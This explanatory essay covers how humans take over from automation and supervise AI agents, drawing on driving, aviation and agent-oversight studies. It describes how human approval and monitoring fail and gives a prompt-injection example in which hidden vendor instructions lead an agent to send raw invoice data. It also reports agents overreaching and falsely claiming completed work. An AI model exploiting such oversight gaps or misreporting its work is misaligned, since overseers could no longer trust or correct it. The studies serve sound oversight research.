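The shop could run such a drill with a copy of its queue and a simulated bank. The clerk would press stop while one payment was in progress, the second agent was waiting for the warehouse and several emails were scheduled. She would then try the agent's login, check whether any emails went out and watch the bank's list for new payments. The shop could then measure the final stage of its time budget as the time between her order and the last change.

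## Experiments with drivers, pilots and plant operators who take over from automation

A shutdown drill measures how quickly a stop takes effect, but not how well the clerk understands the work she has just taken over. In the invented 60-second response, she had 30 seconds to understand it. For more than forty years, researchers have studied how people take over from automation, mostly in simulated control rooms, cockpits and cars.

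### When the computer makes the choice

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make a series of car-navigation decisions. Some participants decided without help, and others received advice from an expert system, a program that could work out an answer. For the rest, the system acted only with their consent, acted unless they vetoed its choice, or decided by itself. The system then failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

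People who had left the decisions to the system took longer to decide after it failed. The delay coincided with low situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next). Participants still knew the facts on their screens but had a weaker understanding of what those facts meant for the trip. The screens showed the same information at every level of automation, so missing information could not explain the difference. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one.

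If the same thing happens at the refund desk, a clerk who watches the agent's payments could understand the queue less well than one who decides each refund herself, even if both read every email.

Later experiments had mixed results. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) used a control task that kept changing as people worked. Awareness tended to rise with automation, and recovery after a failure hardly depended on it.

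### Eighteen experiments combined

A 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Its main finding was that more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens performance when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this finding in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). They call it the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

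The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each experiment by how much they automated. A system counted as more automated if it took over more of a stage of the work or reached a later stage. The four stages were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The researchers then calculated a rank correlation for each experiment, which is +1 if a measure always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls and 0 if there is no consistent trend. The averages were:

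| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures show how consistently the measures changed together, not how much worse people became. The researchers ranked conditions only by whether they differed significantly, so large and small losses counted the same. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

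The trade-off was sharpest where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the same research team ran both. The result fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, but it is weak evidence for an exact boundary.

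The meta-analysis also found no middle level of automation that brought the benefits without the drawback. It recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they might have to take over. An unattended AI agent does both by itself.

### Eight nuclear crews and a faulty valve

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed operators in a full-scope simulator that replicates a nuclear plant's control room. Eight crews of three ran test procedures, once by hand and three times with a computerised procedure system that did increasing amounts of the work. In every scenario, a valve that should have closed stayed open.

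Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the meta-analysis had found. The study found no effect on how the crews handled the fault or on their workload. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be careful about applying results from simple tasks to complex workplaces. In an earlier exchange with another researcher, they had argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so how people behave in one does not predict how they behave in the other.

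Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The valve failed, but the procedure system kept working, so the crews never had to manage without it. The researchers measured awareness by asking the crews which readings were important rather than what the readings were. The study did not measure routine performance, which is half of the supposed trade-off. Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference. The crews also reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning answered these points in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their conclusion.

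The objection about the valve seems the most serious, because a crew with a working guide has no obvious reason to handle a plant fault worse. The crews were also unlikely to be caught off guard, since they probably expected another fault after the first scenario and had no other tasks competing for their attention. The study suggests that trained, attentive people can work with a good deal of automation without losing track of the plant. It offers little evidence about a clerk who returns to an agent after hours of other work, or one whose agent caused the error.

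### How quickly drivers take back a car

Researchers have timed takeovers most often in driving. With partial automation (level 2 on the car industry's scale), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. At level 3, the driver can do something else but must be able to take over when the car signals.

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. The mean takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone or doing another task that occupied their eyes. They responded faster if the situation was urgent, if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, or if the request came as a sound or vibration and not only as a visual signal.

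Drivers who respond quickly to a takeover request do not necessarily respond well. In *"Take Over!"*, a simulator study, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those with five seconds acted sooner but generally did worse. Drivers also take longer to steady the car than to grab the wheel. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation handed over control.

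Many cars with partial automation check that drivers have their hands on the wheel. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether this is enough in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. On a test track, people supervised a car that drove almost perfectly until it failed to avoid a stationary car or a bin bag in its path. Reminders kept the drivers' hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, and the researchers had told some of them about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object. They had seen it, but many had expected the car to deal with it.

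Checking that a driver's hands are on the wheel shows that he could steer, but not that he knows he needs to. Similarly, a click on an approval prompt shows that somebody was at the screen, but not what that person understood.

It is less clear how much partial automation changes drivers' attention in general. The meta-analysis *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes conflicting results in earlier studies. Some found that drivers' workload moved away from a suitable level, while others found it similar to that in manual driving. Studies also disagreed about whether drivers look away from the road more.

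### A car that does not count on an answer

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, sets rules for cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways while the driver does something else. When such a car reaches the limit of what it can handle, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. The car must keep driving in the meantime and escalate its warning after at most four seconds.

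If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre. It slows to a stop, normally in its lane, with its hazard lights on, and should brake no harder than 4 m/s². The manoeuvre may not start until at least ten seconds after the takeover demand, unless the car or its automation has a severe fault. At 108 km/h, a car covers 300 metres in ten seconds and needs about 113 more to stop at that rate, so the system has to remain able to drive for more than 400 metres after the demand. For an event that can be planned for, such as the end of the motorway, the system has to issue the demand early enough for the car to stop in time if the driver does not respond.

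If the driver responds to the demand only by taking hold of the wheel, the regulation also requires the car to confirm that the driver is attentive before switching off its automation. The car may skip this check if the driver steers or brakes hard enough to override the automation.

A refund agent could work the same way. If it asks the clerk about a suspicious retry at 2:10 a.m. and she doesn't answer within ten minutes, it could hold that payment, record where it stopped and pause all other retries. The shop would have to define this safe state beforehand and test that the agent can reach it without her. Robotaxis have no driver to ask, so their operators have to arrange remote help.

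Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in the experiments, but much less than the 35 to 40 seconds drivers needed to steady their steering. The regulation protects better against a sleeping driver than against one who responds promptly but misreads the road.

### Pilots without the map display

Drivers in these experiments had usually handed over control only minutes before they had to take it back. Skills take longer than that to fade. Airline pilots are a good group for studying this loss because many of them fly mostly on automation for years.

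In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Most could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the map display, pilots made mistakes in tracking their position, deciding the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

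This only partly supports Bainbridge's argument that skill fades without use, because the pilots' handling of the aircraft held up better than her argument implies. The result is not encouraging for refunds, since the clerk's work is almost entirely keeping track, deciding what comes next and noticing that something is wrong. However, the study is small and did not test the same pilots before their years of automated flying, so it cannot show how much of their difficulty came from lack of practice. Mind-wandering may also be a sign of weaker skill as well as a cause.

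### From one car to several agents

Endsley and Kiris's experiment may still be relevant to AI agents despite its age, because its participants had to make decisions rather than steer. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke similarly argue that AI that helps people decide often automates their thinking unintentionally, and may leave them as passive supervisors who reflect and learn less. This suggests that an agent's user should keep making some of the substantive choices, such as which of two plans to follow, instead of only approving the agent's choice.

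The takeover times are much harder to apply. A driver returns to a single, continuous task that he has practised for years, and he can see most of what he needs to know through the windscreen. The clerk at 5 a.m. has to reconstruct seven hours of work from a trace, a queue and a bank's list, but most of her queue can wait while she reads. The few seconds measured in driving therefore don't indicate how long she needs.

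In most takeover experiments, participants also get a signal when they need to act. The refund agent gave the clerk no signal before it made duplicate payments, so her situation was more like that of the drivers on the test track.

Someone who runs five coding agents also has to work out which one needs attention, remember what she asked it to do, and then switch to the next one. None of these experiments tested that. Drivers holding a phone are a rough comparison, and they were slower to take over even though they only had to put the phone down and look at one road.

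The nuclear crews were licensed and the pilots had flown by hand, but an agent's user may never have learned the task. For example, someone who cannot program can ask an agent to build an online shop. If the payment page fails, she can stop the agent but will need someone else to take over.

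## Experiments with people who supervise AI agents

Even a user who can program may miss a fault in a payment page written by an agent, especially if the page passes the available tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with 36 people who knew at least basic Python and supervised a coding agent as it wrote small functions.

### Code that passes its checks

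Each participant did six tasks. In two, the agent wrote correct code, and in two it wrote code with a defect that made an automatic check fail. In the other two, the code had a silent defect, meaning one that the check did not detect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the check covered only basic functionality.

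Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Halfway through, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done, but their average confidence on tasks with silent defects barely changed, from 4.17 in the first half to 4.09 in the second.

One of the functions had to add up a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this. A participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, or else find the mistake by reading the code. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded how far participants got:

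| Stage | Silent-defect tasks that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Investigated a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects without going through all these stages. They most often failed at an early stage. In 23 tasks, they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five tasks, they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

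More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, though some of the extra time must have gone into repairs. They also spent 62% of their time not typing when they resolved a defect, against 43% when they didn't, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer would therefore learn little about how well someone supervises an agent by counting clicks and keystrokes.

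A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a failed check, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and catching two more defects would have raised the rate from 9% to 27%. Across all the tasks, participants caught about 39% of silent defects before they had seen a visible failure and 40% afterwards. The researchers call the short-lived effect suggestive, and it needs a larger experiment.

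The overall rate of 39% also depends on the defects the researchers chose. Participants resolved 75% of the defects in the refund function but only 8% in another task. The tasks were short and the researchers planted the defects, so the study does not measure how many errors programmers miss in their own projects. It shows that people can make several checks, feel confident and still miss a defect that one well-chosen test would expose.

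### One dangerous command among many prompts

With an approval prompt, the supervisor judges one action instead of a whole program, which seems easier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers in a coding environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

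The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, which decides in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, and the other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If either of them could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The other 110 would have run.

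Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different testers rather than the same person over time. The post doesn't explain how the timing of the dangerous command was chosen. If it depended on the tester's pace, the people who reached 50 prompts might simply have been those who clicked fastest.

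Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and the same post announces that auto mode will become the default for most individual and team plans. According to the programmer Simon Willison, who interviewed two Anthropic employees on stage, one of them claimed before the data appeared that the main risks were far lower with auto mode than with the average human reviewer.

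The setting was also artificial. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. They were not working on their own projects and had no files of their own to lose, so they may have read less carefully than they would at work. But real users also have deadlines and may be just as eager to dismiss a prompt.

A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100% on this test, and the post does not report how many harmless commands the classifier or the testers blocked. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, so it probably did not score well here by blocking everything, but those tests used a different set of actions. The experiment is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command without noticing it, but weaker evidence that a classifier would do six or seven times as well as the people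 who use Claude Code in their jobs.

### Rules that send the decision back

Letting users set rules in advance is one way to reduce the number of prompts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

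One group approved or refused each action, and a second left these decisions to an AI model. The third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

The group with rules saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but its rate of blocking overreach was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that judged every action, and 14.5 points lower than the AI model's. The rules did not reliably save time when the time spent setting them was included.

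Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions while the agent was working. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and participants approved the other 133 when prompted. Yan compared the three designs as wholes, so the study does not show why people with rules approved more. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

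The 140 rules came from 35 people, four from each. These people faced 245 overreach actions in total and let 60% through. This implies that people who judged every action blocked about 60%, slightly more than the AI model at about 54%. By contrast, Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6%, far fewer than its classifier.

Several differences could explain this. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, which described everyday actions, and they had practised judging examples beforehand. Anthropic's testers reviewed technical commands, and some had already answered 50 or more prompts. The AI reviewers and the unwanted actions also differed. The success rate of human approval therefore varies, and a company that relies on it should test its own prompts with its own staff.

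### Editing a plan and taking over a step

Users can also correct an agent's plan before it acts. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent used GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. It first wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action.

The researchers divided participants into four groups, depending on whether they could edit the plan and whether they could check and change each action. The table shows how often the task ended correctly, on average and for three of the tasks:

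| Task | Agent alone | User edits plan | User checks actions | User does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |
| Exchange currency | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Set an alarm | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

The effect of involving the user depended on where the error was. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them unless the user split the step. The trip plan was good, but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary, which users could correct only while the agent was acting. The alarm plan was correct, and users who edited it sometimes made it worse.

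Involvement did not help people judge when to trust the agent. He et al. counted participants as right when they trusted a high-quality plan or distrusted a flawed one. In all four groups, participants were right about half the time. They usually trusted the good plans, but most also trusted the flawed ones, which were neatly structured and covered most of the task. Newer models may write fewer flawed plans, in which case users would have fewer mistakes to correct and more opportunities to make a good plan worse.

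The experiment also recorded takeovers of single steps. A user could reject the agent's next action, choose another from a list and fill in its details by hand. Of the 124 people who could do this, 105 did so at least once, for a total of 445 actions. However, they could not take over the rest of the task or return to the plan once the agent had started. For example, a user who noticed during the currency exchange that the second transaction was missing could not add it.

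The researchers measured whether each task ended correctly. This measure does not capture how quickly people understood the situation when they took over, or how many of their 445 actions corrected an error. This kind of simulation also leaves out some of the harder parts of a takeover, such as dealing with actions still in progress.

Newer experiments measure takeovers directly, but an AI agent takes over rather than a person. *Handoff Debt* (2026) interrupted coding agents at 510 points and had successor agents continue from those points in 6,120 runs. Successors that received context from the earlier work needed fewer steps to work out what had happened than those that received only the code.

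Even with that context, a successor may not be able to finish the task. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) therefore measures separately whether a successor finds the relevant evidence in the earlier work and whether it meets the task's requirements. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested agents that took over computer tasks after an error. In several cases, agents that took over later were more likely to notice the error but less likely to complete the task. By then, the information available to them might no longer include the original cause, in which case they had to return to the application or source data to find it.

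Someone taking over from an agent could face the same difficulty, but these results can't show how long she would need or how often she would succeed. She would read a long trace more slowly than a model, but she may know the customers and can phone the bank. Few experiments seem to measure how well people complete work they take over from an AI agent.

### Flowchart, citation or specification

A person has to find an agent's error before she can correct it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies to test how the display of a trace affects people's ability to find errors. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents.

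In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once using Magentic-UI's ordinary trace, a long list of actions with summaries and screenshots. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent had estimated the youth price after failing to find it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer.

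The participant who believed an inaccurate log was doing another of these tasks, in which she added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The log listed three items, but her shopping cart held two. She had access to both the log and the live browser, but had to compare them herself.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays, which participants could use alongside the original trace:

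- **Flowchart:** shows the agent's main actions as connected boxes. For the aquarium, a reader could follow the agent from looking up prices to calculating the saving.
- **Citation:** explains the answer in a short text with underlined phrases. Clicking on a phrase, such as a ticket price, opens a screenshot that supports it.
- **Specification:** lists the requirements that a correct answer must meet and the assumptions the agent made. A requirement might be that the price covers two adults and two children, and an assumption that the family brings no guests.

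Participants then judged whether finished answers were right:

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | All answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

The flowchart seems to have led participants to focus on whether the agent's approach made sense. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow sensible steps and still read the wrong price in one of them. The specification drew attention to the requirements the answer had to meet, but some participants found it hard to relate to the agent's actions and went back to the full trace. Each display came with different questions, so some of the differences between displays may reflect how hard the questions were.

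### Faster, more confident and no more accurate

The final interface combined the specification with the original trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Another 12 people each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary display. Half the answers were wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation and corrected for small samples. The standard deviation measures how much individual results vary. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

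| Measure | Ordinary display | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The new interface saved 41 seconds on the errors that people found, but the interval for that saving includes zero, so there may have been no real saving. Across all answers, the average saving was only 12 seconds.

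Participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new interface and 35 with the ordinary display. The published averages also imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new interface did not help them catch more errors. The difference came from the right answers, of which participants wrongly rejected two with the ordinary display and none with the new one.

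The effect on confidence was large, at 0.85. If confidence ratings follow a bell curve, the typical person who missed an error with the new interface was more confident than about 80% of those who missed one with the ordinary display. With 11 missed errors for each display, this figure is also uncertain. But the direction of the effect is worrying, because a confident reviewer has less reason to look again.

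The interface may have encouraged this confidence. It put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had met according to the trace. The researchers added the ticks by hand and followed the trace even when it was wrong, so they also ticked requirements that the agent falsely claimed to have met.

### The same facts in a different order

The new interface added ticks, links and explanations to the ordinary trace, so the study cannot separate the effect of organising information from the effect of adding it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate these two effects for approval prompts.

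In one example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who does not connect it with the earlier step.

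Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays (20 people per display). The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log. The fourth organised the same facts around the action's consequence. For the invoices, it showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. Volunteers had to decide for themselves whether this broke the rule.

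| Display | Unsafe requests approved, out of 120 | Safe requests approved, out of 120 | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 | 110 | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 52 | 108 | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | 39 | 105 | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence and evidence | 29 | 103 | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, so a record clearly helps. Even with the full log, people approved about a third of the unsafe requests. Organising the same facts around the consequence reduced that share to about a quarter and saved roughly five seconds per decision. After adjusting for other factors, Hossain and colleagues estimate the reduction at 7.9 percentage points. The plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the advantage of reorganising the log is promising but not established.

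The consequence display did not help with violations that depended on several linked steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with the display and seven of 30 with the log. The study also assumed that the software had found the right consequence to show. In a separate test, the monitoring program behind the display detected 89.2% of violations. The display would therefore sometimes omit the crucial connection, and people using it might be less likely to search the log for what was missing.

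A reader with access to a record can therefore still miss the error in it. To find the error, the reader has to know which facts to compare and recognise what the comparison means. A short summary of the duplicate payments could show the clerk that comparison, but only if it took the payments from the bank's list. A summary based only on the agent's account could put a green tick beside all nine duplicates.

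## How people supervise agents in everyday use

In an experiment, researchers know which errors they planted and can count how many people missed them. Records of everyday use cover far more people doing real work, but usually nobody knows how many errors there were to find. Most of the records also come from programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

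Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the use of Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which replaces Claude Code's approval prompts, in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

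These figures compare lighter users with heavier ones, who may have wanted fewer prompts from the start. The analysis included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day.

The longest turns also got longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat. The median stayed at around 45 seconds. Because the rise was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, Anthropic suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it. However, the length of a turn doesn't show how much of it the user watched.

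Claude Code sometimes stopped by itself to ask a question. Anthropic reports that on the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Elsewhere in the same study, Anthropic reports that Claude Code asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. These are different comparisons, and both may be true. Anthropic also warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

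### A second set of coding sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check, based on almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code, and the comparison below uses only those sessions.

| Measure | Anthropic's study | Open-source developers |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
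| 99.9th percentile | Over 45 minutes in January | 55 minutes |
| User interrupts | 5% to 9% of turns | 3.5% to 5.2% of turns |
| Agent asks for clarification | More than twice as often as users interrupt, on the most complex tasks | 3.0% to 3.2% of turns |

The open-source developers interrupted the agent more often than it asked them questions. Their figures cover tasks of every difficulty, which may explain part of the difference. These developers are also early adopters who agreed to make their sessions public, so they may not work like other users.

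Interruptions were only a small part of how users supervised the agent. After about 46% of prompts, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure once it had finished its turn. Programmers can usually restore the earlier code at that point, but at the refund desk a correction would often come after the money had been paid out.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Almost half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything.

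One reading is that people have sensibly moved from approving steps to monitoring the work. They review the plan closely, because one decision there affects many later steps, then let the agent run and step in if something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) fits this reading. It analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people typically make most decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

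The other reading is that people now review agents' actions less carefully. They tire of approving prompts and eventually turn them off. They may then interrupt more often only because they notice mistakes halfway through the work that they could have refused at a prompt. When Anthropic announced auto mode as the default, it suggested that many users approve prompts by reflex. Its experiment, in which testers blocked few dangerous commands, also suggests this.

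The approval rate can't decide between these readings. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 prompts, 100 of them for harmful actions. A careful reviewer and one who refuses 3% of prompts at random could produce the same rate:

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions refused | 90 | 3 |
| Harmless actions refused | 210 | 297 |
| Harmful actions approved | 10 | 97 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

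Interruptions and rejected plans are just as ambiguous. A user who interrupts 9% of turns may be stopping the agent from deleting files, or she may have changed her mind about the colour of a button. Anthropic would need to know how many harmful actions the agent attempted, and how many of them people caught in time, to judge how well people monitor it.

Anthropic has published one comparison of the harm that occurred under manual approval and in auto mode. It covered only sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is some evidence against manual approval, but users had chosen their own modes and may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded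 the harm. The comparison also omits harm that the safety system missed and harmful actions that people stopped, so it doesn't show what share of harmful actions people caught.

In the open-source sessions, users pushed back about equally often whether they wrote some of the code themselves or left virtually all of it to the agent. Yet Baumann and colleagues found 0.47 new security warnings per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote virtually everything, compared with 0.15 when the work was shared. The same amount of pushback evidently does not guarantee equally safe code, although the warnings came from an automatic scanner and the two groups of projects may have differed in other ways.

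### Severe failures may be the hardest to notice

People can only interrupt an agent over a problem they notice. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for such problems in 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. They counted cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect, for example by doing more than asked or claiming to have done something it had not. They excluded cases where the agent simply could not do the task.

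They found 4,367 posts that described such a failure and sorted the failures into 23 types. The 2.7% figure doesn't measure how often agents fail, because people are more likely to post about unusual or frustrating experiences, many posts don't describe a particular task, and the program that searched the posts missed about a third of the failures in a test.

The researchers then showed descriptions of failures to 73 experienced users. The failures these users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. If they are right, people who interrupt an agent mostly catch the milder problems. But these are opinions, and nobody tested whether the participants would notice the failures while working.

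Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than those who had not. They may have learned to spot it, but people who had the failure without noticing it would also say they had never had it. The same problem affects reports of how common each failure is. Participants reported agents that kept running without making progress among the most common failures, and the fewest reported agents that exposed sensitive information. Users can see that an agent is stuck but may see no sign of a leak, so leaks may be underreported.

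### When people step in, and whether a model can predict it

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* examines human interventions in ordinary web tasks. Twenty people each used the browser agent CowPilot for ten set tasks and ten of their own choosing. The set tasks included finding used cars and checking the trade-in value of a video game. On average, people carried out 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in a set task and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in a task they chose themselves.

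Users stepped in for three main reasons: the agent had made a mistake or was repeating itself, it could not operate a page (for instance, because of a drop-down menu), or it was doing something the user did not want. In the last case, some users had not stated their preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent about to ignore it. An intervention therefore does not always mean that the agent made an error.

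The researchers sorted participants into four styles:

- **Hands-off** users rarely intervened.
- **Hands-on** users intervened often and alternated with the agent.
- **Collaborative** users made short corrections and gave the task back.
- **Takeover** users stepped in late and usually finished the task themselves.

These styles are a useful description rather than an established classification, because the study covered only 20 people and the researchers had set the program to find four groups.

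The researchers also trained language models to predict, before each step, whether the user would intervene. Training improved the models' accuracy by 61.4% to 63.4%. Users rated a working web agent 36.8% more useful with the trained models built in.

Judging these predictions is harder than it sounds. People intervened at about one step in eight in the data, so a model that never predicted an intervention would be right about 87% of the time. The researchers therefore also scored the timing:

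score = σ(*c* − 0.2 Σ*d*²) / σ(1)

Here *c* is 1 if the model predicts the exact step and 0 if it does not, and *d* is the number of steps between each earlier false alarm and the real intervention. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the score positive, and a perfect prediction scores 1. A model that never predicts an intervention scores 0.68, while one that predicts the right step but raises one false alarm three steps earlier scores 0.42. This scoring may suit someone shopping for shoes, who loses little if the agent picks the wrong pair. For an agent that makes payments, a missed intervention usually does more harm than an unnecessary question.

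The models also learn when people intervene, which is not always when they should. If clerks overlook duplicate payments, a model trained on their behaviour will learn that these payments don't need human input. The training data left out the hands-off users.

### One fly, one frame

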